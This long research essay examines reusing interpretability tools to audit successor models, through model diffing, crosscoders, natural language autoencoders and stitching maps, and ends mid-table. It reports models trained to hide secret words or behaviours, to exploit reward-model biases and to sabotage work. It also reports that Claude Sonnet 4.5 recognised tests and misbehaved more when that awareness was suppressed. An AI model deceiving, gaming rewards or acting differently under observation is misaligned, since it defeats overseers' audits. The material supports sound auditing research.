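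The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. A plain copy writes nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first train the pair on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this stage, the descriptions preserve 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original activation, while the reconstructor is trained to reduce its error by ordinary supervised learning. This raises the preserved variance to 60 to 80%.

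NLA descriptions have helped in real audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions included references to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model believed the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but not the answers.

NLAs also produce false claims. These can include a quotation that isn't in the text or the name of a different king from the correct dynasty. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

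### Does each successor need a new NLA?

The reinforcement learning stage of training a verbaliser for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) say in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that training a new verbaliser for each fine-tuned copy of a model would cost more than the audit.

Torrielli and colleagues used the old verbaliser unchanged on 12 copies of four open models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. The verbaliser's descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions. To rule out that the word was inferred from the text alone, they looked at positions where the text was identical for all three words. The right word appeared at 12 to 25% of these, and a wrong word at no more than 2.8%. The descriptions must therefore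 have reflected something that fine-tuning had put into the activations.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured reconstruction quality on a larger set of fine-tuned models, including 20 secret-word models for each of the same four originals. After light fine-tuning, the old NLAs lost little reconstruction quality, except on the largest original, Llama-3.3-70B, where the loss was noticeable. Whether size was the cause matters for commercial models, which are larger still, but it is hard to say from only one model of that size. The finding also doesn't extend to heavy retraining, such as that of Qwen2.5-Coder, which has the same architecture as the ordinary Qwen2.5 but trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

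Blasi Núñez and colleagues then gave the verbaliser the difference between the two models' activations, a kind of input it had not been trained on. It named the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. On emergent misalignment, the method did better than a baseline that used only answers, but worse than the best existing diffing methods.

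Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build the NLAs for Anthropic's largest models from snapshots taken before or early in reinforcement learning. They say that these NLAs appear to transfer to the pretrained model and to other versions, but that they "did not study this carefully". This suggests that an NLA can still work after a good deal of further reinforcement learning, though without figures we can't say how much.

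Moon, ship and snow are ordinary words that every verbaliser has already learned, but an update might teach the successor something its predecessor had never encountered. A verbaliser copied from the predecessor would have no knowledge of it. Anthropic's main auditing test shows why this could matter. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from invented documents about an Oxford study, to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. NLA descriptions sometimes named the study, although the NLA's training text never mentioned it. But the researchers had started that NLA from the altered model, so its weights already contained the knowledge. They interpret the result as evidence that training the NLA drew this knowledge out.

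The obvious experiment is to repeat the audit with an NLA copied from the model before it was trained on the documents. If that NLA failed, auditors could still use an inherited NLA to track familiar concepts, but would need a new one to search for unfamiliar ones.

### Do neurons keep their jobs?

Most of these difficulties come from adding a second trained object, a dictionary or an NLA, on top of the model. An essay published on 15 October 2026 by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that auditors may be able to do without one. Cammarata disputes the view that single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. In extracts quoted by the newsletter thezvi, he estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative.)

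Cammarata argues that neurons grow by what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. To someone who sees only the final neuron, it looks like a random mixture. He also says that a famous neuron in an image model, which responded to both cats and cars, detects a V shape found in both.

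Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a second count. In 2023, at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The margin of error for that sample is about 4 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the increase. A looser standard might explain some of it, and thezvi warns that the 1.7% and a later figure of 90% aren't directly comparable.

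Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He says that several of its examples still look mixed and calls it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also points out that neurons act in combination, so a harmless label on each one doesn't show that they are harmless together. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining neurons, assumes, contrary to Cammarata, that many neurons respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns. Cammarata calls the Qwen3-32B audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

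If he is right, an auditor could compare the two models by running the same texts through both and listing the neurons whose activity had changed. Neuron 4,000 in a given layer of the predecessor is still neuron 4,000 in a fine-tuned successor, whereas retraining a dictionary gives its features new numbers.

The Qwen and GPT-2 counts each come from a single finished model, so they don't show whether labels persist through fine-tuning. Under Cammarata's own theory, neurons grow new branches as they learn, so further training could give an old neuron another one. The neuron's main function and label would stay the same, but the label would omit the new branch. To find it, the auditor would have to look at the texts where the neuron is active in the successor but not in the predecessor, not just those where it is most active.

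### A re-check before reuse

An auditor can run four checks before relying on an old dictionary. Each check needs to be run on both the predecessor and the successor for comparison, using text that includes the chat template and answers written by the successor.

1. Reconstruction error. Measure FVU separately for each kind of text, since an average over web pages can hide a failure on chats. Also count the active latents. In Gemma 3 under magnitude pruning, the count fell from 11.4 to 4.5, a clearer warning than the error itself.
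2. Task loss. Replace the layer's activations with their reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts text. A common score is (*Z* − *R*) / (*Z* − *O*), where *O* is the ordinary loss, *R* the loss with reconstructions and *Z* the loss with the layer's activations set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 10, the score is 6.8/7, or 0.97. The auditor should compare *O* between the two models too, because that is where the damage to the pruned Gemma 3 would have shown.
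3. A sample of labels. Give a person or a language model the old label and some new texts, and ask which texts will activate the latent in the successor. Include every latent on which the old audit relied, plus a random sample of the rest.
4. Repeated steering. Add and remove each important feature in the successor at the strength used before, and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length.

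The random sample can miss many wrong labels. If 300 sampled labels all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. In a dictionary the size of Minder and colleagues' Gemma crosscoder, which has 62,373 shared latents, up to about 620 labels could still be wrong.

The amount of work needed depends on which check fails. A dictionary that fails the first two checks needs more training on the successor's activations. If only some labels fail, the auditor can rewrite them. If the labels hold but steering no longer works, the tools are still usable, but the old finding no longer holds and the auditor has to investigate that behaviour again. An inherited NLA needs one further check, in which the auditor compares its statements with the original text and counts the false ones for each model.

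A successor can pass all of these checks and still contain a feature that the old dictionary lacks. The feature will hardly affect the reconstruction error if it is rare, and it has no label to sample and no known direction to steer. Diffing methods that learn from both models are meant to find such features.

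## What happens when the architecture or the pretraining run changes?

The checks above require running the predecessor's dictionary on the successor. If the developer pretrains the next model from new random weights, the dictionary may not fit, or it may run and produce nonsense. An auditor then has to work out how the two models' internals correspond before reusing any part of the old audit.

### What separately trained models no longer share

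The most basic problem is that a newly pretrained model doesn't share its predecessor's coordinate system, even if it has the same architecture. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the predecessor represents a property with the vector (1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives that vector a score of 1. The new model might represent the same property just as clearly with (0, 1), but the old probe would score it 0. Rotating all of a model's activations and adjusting its weights to match wouldn't change its answers, so the direction that represents a concept depends largely on chance. A fine-tuned model avoids this problem because it inherits its predecessor's directions.

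Models with different architectures have even less in common. Each activation has 2,880 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, so a probe built for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Layer numbers also stop matching, since Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and Qwen3-4B has 36. Researchers usually compare layers about halfway through each model, but those layers may not do the same thing.

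Two models can even have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The first model's tokenizer might keep "1989" whole while the second's splits it into "198" and "9", so the second model has two activations where the first has one.

### Aligning the tokens

Jiralerspong and Bricken align tokens by comparing the text they represent. Their procedure steps through both token lists together and pairs two activations when the tokens match. When the tokens differ, it adds tokens to the shorter side until the texts match, so "198" becomes "198" plus "9". It then pairs the activations of the last token on each side, because both models have processed all of "1989" by then.

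This worked on more than 99% of 1,000 text samples for each of the two model pairs. Most failures were chats, often with unusual characters such as emoji or curly quotation marks.

The procedure also skips special tokens, which would normally include the markers in a chat template, so it could miss the many chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found were active mainly on those markers.

### Learning a linear map between models

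Once the texts are aligned, the simplest repair is model stitching. Researchers run the same text through both models and fit a matrix *W* and a constant vector *b* so that

*y* ≈ *Wx* + *b*

where *x* is an activation in one model and *y* is the matching activation in the other. In the two-dimensional example, *W* would be a rotation that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). An auditor could then translate an old steering direction *d* into *Wd*. The constant drops out because a direction is the difference between two activations.

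*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) tested how often such a map exists. The study fitted maps between Llama-3.2-3B and nine other open models on 40,000 text positions. It then checked, on 4,096 new positions, whether each translated activation was closer to the target model's activation at the same position than to its activations at the other positions.

It was for 98.6 to 99.6% of positions in four of the models, and for no more than 4.7% in the other five, which included Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. Using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama gave the same split. Kim and colleagues don't explain what separates the two groups, so a developer can't tell in advance which group a new architecture will fall into.

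Models from the same family look more promising. The researchers later connected ten more models, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, to the four-model system described below. All ten aligned almost perfectly by the same kind of test. This is the closest their study comes to comparing a model with its newly pretrained successor.

Even for the four compatible models, the linear maps explained only about 35 to 44% of the variance in the activations. An auditor could therefore match activations to the right text and still lose the detail that a particular probe needs.

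### A crosscoder with places reserved for each model

A crosscoder doesn't need a separate map, because it learns different decoder vectors for each model. But as the earlier sections described, ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) in February 2026 to counter this. It divides the dictionary into three partitions before training:

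- latents that only the first model can use
- latents that only the second model can use
- shared latents

With *f*, *p* and *s* as before, the reconstructions are

*x̂* = Σ (first-only and shared) *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

*ŷ* = Σ (second-only and shared) *f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

and training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + α*L*(aux)

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so the loss has no L1 penalty. The auxiliary term *L*(aux), weighted by α = 0.03, trains latents that have stopped activating to reconstruct the remaining error.

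A latent reserved for the first model does not appear in *ŷ*, so errors in reconstructing the second model never affect it, and nothing pushes it to become shared. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the most one-sided latents kept some connection to the other model. The 500 latents that leaned most toward Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, so most would fail the 0.95 cut-off used in Anthropic's earlier work.

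The drawback is that the researchers choose the number of exclusive latents. In the main experiments, they reserved 5% of 131,072 latents for each model, or about 6,550. Two identical models would get the same number, so someone hoping to skip most of an audit can't use a DFC to show that little has changed between two versions.

### The test on synthetic data

The synthetic test mentioned at the start had 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. Each simulated model had 51 exclusive concepts, or 2.5% of the total. To imitate a second architecture, the researchers passed the second model's concepts through a random linear transformation and a shift. They trained each crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent's decoder vector was above 0.8.

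Over five random seeds, the DFC recovered exclusive concepts better than the two alternative designs did. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably normal for real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC.

The drawback was usually more false positives. The researchers suggest that auditors could filter out many of the latents that match no concept by checking whether a language model can use a latent's label to predict which texts activate that latent. This check wouldn't remove latents for concepts the models share, because those latents can have good labels.

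The DFC's advantage in this test is hard to generalize to real models for two reasons. First, one of the alternatives, based on Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' reserved shared latents, requires each reserved latent to have the same decoder vector in both models. That makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but the simulated models had different coordinates, which put this design at a disadvantage. Second, the simulation assumed that one linear transformation relates every shared concept in the two models, whereas real models match much less neatly.

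### Scoring exclusivity in real models

Real models don't come with a list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. To calculate it for a latent, they did the following:

1. They translated its decoder vector into the other model's space, using a stitching map trained independently of the crosscoder.
2. They steered each model with its own version of the vector at a range of strengths, using three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
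3. They had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the two models' behaviour from 1 to 5, and subtracted the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the behaviours had nothing in common. After the researchers removed latents without a clear steering effect, more of the DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 than of an ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided latents, many of which scored 1. Shared latents scored almost the same in both types of crosscoder.

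However, the score depends heavily on the translation. Steering Llama with one latent made it describe itself as a floating island resort. Qwen, steered with the translated vector, repeated phrases such as "the user is the user". Claude was told to ignore incoherence and gave this latent the maximum exclusivity, but a bad translation would have produced the same result. The published formula also adds the constant *b* when it translates a direction, which could make the vector point in the wrong direction.

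A random sample of latents with the maximum score of 5 gives more reason to doubt that these features are unique to one model. Llama's sample included latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included latents for traditional marriage customs and Django, a tool for building websites. Any general language model can represent these subjects. A score of 5 is evidence that one linear map failed to match the feature to the other model, which might still have a good feature for the same thing.

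### What the DFC found in two comparisons

The first comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the second was between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Both used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats.

The Communist Party and American exceptionalism features came from the first comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered each across 30 prompts and found that it had a strong effect in the model it came from and almost none in the other. When they steered Llama with the American feature and asked it to describe Italy, it described the United States. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the debate over "debt trap" lending by China.

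In the second comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics, though it mostly invented them. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. This feature is the best evidence that the method can discover something unexpected, because the researchers did not know about it, while earlier research had led them to suspect the political features.

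The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature, which Anthropic presents as confirmation of the first result. The confirmation is weaker than one from an unrelated model would be, because DeepSeek built this model on a Qwen3-8B base.

For the first comparison, the researchers trained five DFCs.

| Feature | Model | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Qwen | 5 of 5 |
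| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 of 5 |
| "Debt trap" lending | Qwen | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | Qwen | 2 of 5 |

Three of the five runs used different seeds with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, and the other two reserved 1% and 3%. American exceptionalism appeared in only two of the three 5% runs. The Communist Party feature's description also varied, covering Chinese dissidents and human rights in one run and authoritarian governments more generally in another, so "5 of 5" means that every run found something in this area. An auditor who trained only one DFC could easily miss a narrower feature.

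Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive features don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. They had Claude pick out the ones that looked relevant to safety, which left 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Many features on one list had a similar feature on the other, including those for hacking, violence and sexual content. When they prompted the models on these subjects, both refused in similar ways. They suspect that the two models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

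They also distinguish a representation from a concept. The Communist Party feature's place in Qwen's partition means that Qwen has a direction for the party's positions with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still have information about those positions. So if a successor's refusal feature is classified as exclusive, the successor may only have learned a different way to refuse. Its developer still has to repeat the old steering experiments, because the evidence about the old mechanism no longer applies.

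The DFC may also be unsuitable for a fine-tuned successor, because mirror features appeared in preliminary experiments comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions.

### Carrying a steering vector to another model

The shared partition can translate a steering vector without a stitching map. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions that made Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts, which they had found without using the crosscoder. For each direction *v*, they picked the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors:

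*v*(Qwen) = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Each weight *w*ᵢ is the cosine similarity between *v* and the latent's Llama vector. They then rescaled the result to the length of the original.

No single latent was close to any of the three directions (the highest similarity was 0.38, for sycophancy), so the method had to build each trait from several latents. The sycophancy vector still made Qwen flattering, and the hallucination vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector transferred less exactly, making Llama dark and nihilistic but Qwen manipulative.

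These results are unscored example answers, so they don't show how reliably the translation works. The top latents behind the hallucination vector unexpectedly stood for formal and corporate writing, so an auditor could not have worked out what the vector did from their labels alone. Computing a fresh steering vector on the successor is usually easy, so for an audit the method is useful mainly as a test of whether the two models are aligned.

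### One dictionary for several models

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues instead built a shared activation space with 3,072 dimensions and gave each model an encoder into it and a decoder out of it. Training had three aims: each model's own decoder should recover its original activations, other models' decoders should be able to decode them too, and different models' activations for the same text should end up close together in the shared space.

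The shared space was trained on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, then frozen. OLMo-2-7B was added by training only its own encoder and decoder on 100,000 positions of unlabelled text. About 10,000 positions would have given almost the same match with the other models.

An auditor could then train one SAE in the shared space and use it for every connected model. The researchers did this with 32,768 latents, leaving OLMo out of the training. The table shows how much the text-prediction loss rose when they replaced a layer's activations with reconstructions from either an SAE trained on that model alone or the shared SAE.

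| Model | Own SAE | Shared SAE | Shared ÷ own | Function retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.090 | 0.268 | 3.0 | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 | 0.061 | 0.349 | 5.7 | 95.7% |
| SmolLM2 | 0.078 | 0.284 | 3.6 | 96.8% |
| Falcon3 | 0.082 | 0.189 | 2.3 | 98.8% |
| OLMo (added later) | 0.128 | 0.398 | 3.1 | 93.8% |

The last column uses a scale where the model's own SAE is 100% and setting the layer to zero is 0%. Zeroing the layer raised the loss by 4.5 to 8.7, so much that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well on this scale. The ratios are more useful to an auditor choosing between the dictionaries, and by that measure the shared SAE did clearly worse on every model.

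Its FVU was 0.132 to 0.145 for the four original models and 0.106 for OLMo, where lower is better. These figures measure error inside the shared space and leave out whatever the encoder and decoder lose. After being encoded into the shared space and decoded back, OLMo's activations kept only 73% of their variance, compared with at least 98% for the original four. OLMo's activations have more dimensions than the shared space, which probably explains some of the loss. Qwen3-14B, the largest model they connected, kept just 59%.

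The features themselves matched quite well, and pairs that included OLMo matched as well as the rest. Each text position activates 32 latents, and for any two models the sets had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either) of about 0.6, which means about 24 of the 32 were the same. The other eight or so differ even though both models are given the same text, so a label from one model is still only a hypothesis about another.

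Probes also transferred. One set of probes, trained on the four original models' shared activations, did about as well on those models as separate probes for each. On OLMo, the set averaged 0.959, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But some of the tasks were easy. For example, the toxicity probe had to distinguish toxic online comments from news articles, which it could do by recognising the writing style.

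An existing natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B could also describe the other models' activations. A classifier trained on its descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations identified the kind of text 95% of the time for Qwen2.5, 88–94% for the four original models, and 85% for OLMo. Nearly all of OLMo's drop came from sentiment, where the classifier was right only 6% of the time, a failure that an overall score alone would not have revealed. A probe on the shared activations could still detect sentiment in OLMo, so the information was lost between the shared space and the written description.

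In a final experiment, the researchers translated an activation from one model and used another model's later layers to finish the prediction. Across different model pairs, the predicted token matched the receiving model's usual next token 72 to 88% of the time. When the activation came from Llama and Qwen's later layers completed a sentence about which AI model it was, the answer was "Qwen". A translated activation can carry over what the text is about while the later layers still determine how the model uses it, so a finding about behaviour needs a new test on the successor.

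The shared space is also a poor place to look for new concepts. Part of the training loss pulled OLMo's encoded activations toward the average of the four older models. That term would penalize a concept that only OLMo had, although the round-trip requirement would favor keeping it. Even if the concept survived, the frozen SAE would have no latent trained for it.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

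In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router picks a few small subnetworks to process each token, while a dense model uses all its weights for every token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares one five-layer model of each kind, with the same number of parameters active per token. The researchers trained both models from scratch on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories, then trained crosscoders on the output of the third layer.

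The low penalty that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had given reserved shared latents worked for fine-tuned models but led to poor reconstructions here. A penalty about 0.7 times the usual one worked better. The best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It had 18,940 latents classed as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

"Only" is a loose label here, because the cut-offs were 0.3 and 0.7 on Minder and colleagues' scale. A latent could count as dense-only even if its decoder in the other model was up to 60% as long as its decoder in the dense model. Nobody checked what the latents meant. The paper also doesn't compare two dense models trained from different seeds, so some of the difference may come from the training run rather than the experts.

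The paper concludes that ordinary crosscoders overestimate what the models share, based on shared latents whose decoder vectors pointed in unrelated directions. We would expect this from two models with different coordinates, even for a concept they both have. The reserved latents pointed the same way in both models only because the design forced them to. The experiment shows that methods for fine-tuned models need adjusting, but it doesn't establish how much dense and mixture-of-experts models share.

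GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the DFC found its copyright feature by comparing it with a dense model. So expert routing doesn't prevent useful diffing, at least when auditors compare activations that all the experts contribute to.

### Which changes break which kind of reuse

The table runs roughly from the changes that are easiest to repair to the hardest.

| Change | What stops working | What an auditor may still reuse | Evidence |
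|---|---|---|---|
| New tokenizer | Token-by-token comparison | Most things, after aligning the text | Measured for alignment; the loss of findings on template markers is inferred |
| New width or depth | Direct use of dictionaries, probes and steering vectors | Tools, through adapters, if the models are compatible | Measured on open models, with larger losses in several wider ones |
| New pretraining run, same architecture | The same tools, because the coordinates change | Tools, through adapters | Inferred from models that differed in other ways too |
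| Expert routing | Findings about particular neurons and circuits | Labels, as hypotheses, after joint training | Diffing measured in two comparisons; the loss of circuits is inferred |
| New training data | The old dictionary's coverage | Tools for familiar concepts | Inferred for successive models |
| Large capability gain | Possibly any finding, and the overall conclusion | Old findings as a list of things to test | Inferred, with no direct test |

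A real successor may change in all these ways at once. The losses then add up, because an error in aligning the text also affects the map, and an error in the map affects every probe that depends on it. Auditors can measure some of the combined loss by testing each inherited tool on labelled examples from the successor.

New data and new capabilities are harder to handle because they can add things that no inherited tool was built to detect. An adapter might transfer a deception probe perfectly, but auditors trained that probe on the kinds of deception the predecessor was capable of. A much more capable successor might deceive in a way that produces a different pattern of activations, or combine familiar features into a plan its predecessor could not have carried out. A DFC might flag some of these changes, but it would list them among thousands of others.

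None of these studies compared a model with a far more capable successor. Their largest model was GPT-OSS-20B, and all the models were either open or built for the experiment. When Anthropic described the DFC in March 2026, it had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

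## How much audit time could reuse save?

Anthropic used a simpler comparison than the DFC when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its frontier models. That audit shows what a diff contributes in practice, but the time saved is harder to estimate because auditors rarely publish their hours.

### How a diff guided the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares an early snapshot from the model's post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) with the final version. The researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They then ran it on the early and final versions with several sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation changed.

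Some of the prompts tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing someone or deleting evidence against itself. On these prompts, the ten features that increased most included several for fake or fictional content. The researchers singled out four features, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The increases suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests. For one set of prompts, the researchers measured activations only on the prompt text, so these features couldn't simply have been activated by the model's own remarks about being tested.

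The published lists give only the ten largest increases for each of six prompt sets, or 60 entries in all. On the four sets that test for misbehaviour, the four chosen features account for 10 of the 40 entries. Many of the other entries concern formatting, such as colons after field names in data files. The researchers could also spot the relevant entries more easily because the model had begun to say more often that it was being tested.

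To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, they suppressed 14 directions: the four features from the diff, six other SAE features, and four directions made by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. On 100 tempting scenarios, over 80% of the unmodified model's responses included a remark that it was being tested, and none showed misbehaviour. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most, whereas suppressing ten random features caused none. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, so test awareness seems to explain only part of the improvement. In other tests, suppression raised misbehaviour to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research and left it at zero on prompts about financial crime.

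In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda credits the success to the simplest of these tools, a subtraction between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user. That takes minutes and doesn't require a diff. The system card gives the diff more credit. In longer simulated conversations, the directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour included the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which the diff had picked out, and a subtraction between fictional and real scenarios. Still, an auditor who already suspected test awareness could have started with the subtraction. Nanda finds SAEs most useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, and a diff probably saves the most time then too.

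The researchers also used Goodfire's amplification method to compare Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4. The amplified model recognised tests more often and earlier, and it was blunter. Anthropic attributes the bluntness to training against sycophancy. The SAE comparison fits this explanation, because features for factual explanation had increased on prompts that test for sycophancy. This is some evidence that a diff can detect the kind of change that OpenAI's reviewers missed in GPT-4o, though the change in Sonnet 4.5 was in the desired direction and the researchers had chosen prompts about sycophancy.

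### Reuse in later audits

Anthropic appears to have reused a dictionary in a similar way for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a third-party summary of that model's system card, describes an SAE trained on a post-training snapshot. According to *Section 4b* of the summary, an automated pipeline identified features for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The pipeline also periodically sampled transcripts from training. Once a feature has a reliable label, auditors can track it through the rest of a training run with little extra searching.

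Auditors can also reuse a question, such as whether a model can distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to do so, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Auditors who know about a problem from an earlier model don't have to discover it again, even if they need new tools to measure it.

### How long do audits take?

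The clearest measure of audit time comes from a blind test of Anthropic's audit process. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and asked a human auditor to tell them apart from two benign ones. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 instructions. The auditor used the agent's reports and transcripts to identify all five models correctly within the allotted two hours, an average of at most 24 minutes per model.

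That figure leaves out the time the agent took to run. The task was also easier than an ordinary audit, because the auditor was looking for one kind of problem and the saboteurs had no training in hiding it. The evidence was behavioural, so the result gives little indication of how long it takes to examine a model's internals.

The two hours of human work were still necessary because the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had recorded clear examples from the other two, but they got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. Treutlein and colleagues add that the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the models with the released Sonnet 4.5, which scores much lower for misalignment. But the two benign models also scored well above the released one, so an auditor relying on that comparison might have flagged all five. Comparing a model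 with a well-behaved predecessor therefore makes bad behaviour easier to notice, but doesn't show which differences are dangerous.

Other sources give time limits or general descriptions of the work. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider use of the model as an agent inside the company, but this doesn't tell us how many hours the full assessment took. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls audits a large investment of researchers' time and describes agents meant to reduce it. One agent, investigating a model trained to keep a goal secret, found the goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when researchers combined the findings of many copies. Another found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a human still had to review many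 transcripts. In an assessment of its own and OpenAI's models, Anthropic says the part using an automated auditing agent was the most labour-intensive.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measure effort in tokens instead of hours. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many pieces of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs made little difference on average.

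They did help a lot with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. If those rates are right and someone can recognise the correct answer, the expected effort falls from 16 runs to 2, or from 400,000 tokens to 50,000. One success is too few to estimate the chat-only rate well, though. On another model, which cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. An auditor could similarly fail to follow up on what a good diff shows.

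None of these studies compares how long the same audit takes with and without a diff. The nearest evidence is from the Activation Difference Lens experiments, where activation differences helped an agent more than 50 prompts did, though only on narrowly fine-tuned models. AuditBench would suit a more direct test because every model in it has a known predecessor. Researchers could also give the agent the original Llama and count how many tokens it needs.

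### Adding up the steps

Without measured times, the best we can do is to list the steps and see which of them dominate.

Fresh audit = building tools + search + labelling + causal tests + judgement

Diff audit = training the comparison + triage of candidates + causal tests + re-checking old findings + judgement

Judgement appears in both because someone still has to decide what the evidence implies about the successor.

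Published numbers exist for part of the triage step. In the DFC comparison of Llama with Qwen, an auditor treating Llama as the successor would start with about 6,550 candidates (5% of 131,072 latents). Claude cut these to 351. If a person took 10 minutes to read each candidate's top texts and decide whether it needs a steering test, the full list would take about 1,090 hours, or 27 weeks of full-time work, and the shortened list about 59 hours.

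Running the machines takes much less time, at least for models of this size. A model uses roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to read a token, so two models with 8 billion weights each would together need about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations for 100 million pairs of tokens. The crosscoder has about 2.1 billion weights, and training it takes roughly six operations per weight for each pair, which adds 1.3 × 10¹⁸. Assuming a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the whole job would take about three hours. Real runs take longer because moving and storing data takes time, and larger models need proportionally more computation.

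The table uses the 59 hours in a complete example. All the other hours are assumptions, including one hour to causally test each new candidate and one to re-check each old finding.

| Fresh audit | Hours | Diff audit | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tools | 40 | Training and checking the comparison | 40 |
| Search | 160 | Triage of 351 candidates | 59 |
| Labelling | 80 | Re-checking 40 old findings | 40 |
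| Causal tests | 80 | Causal tests of 40 candidates | 40 |
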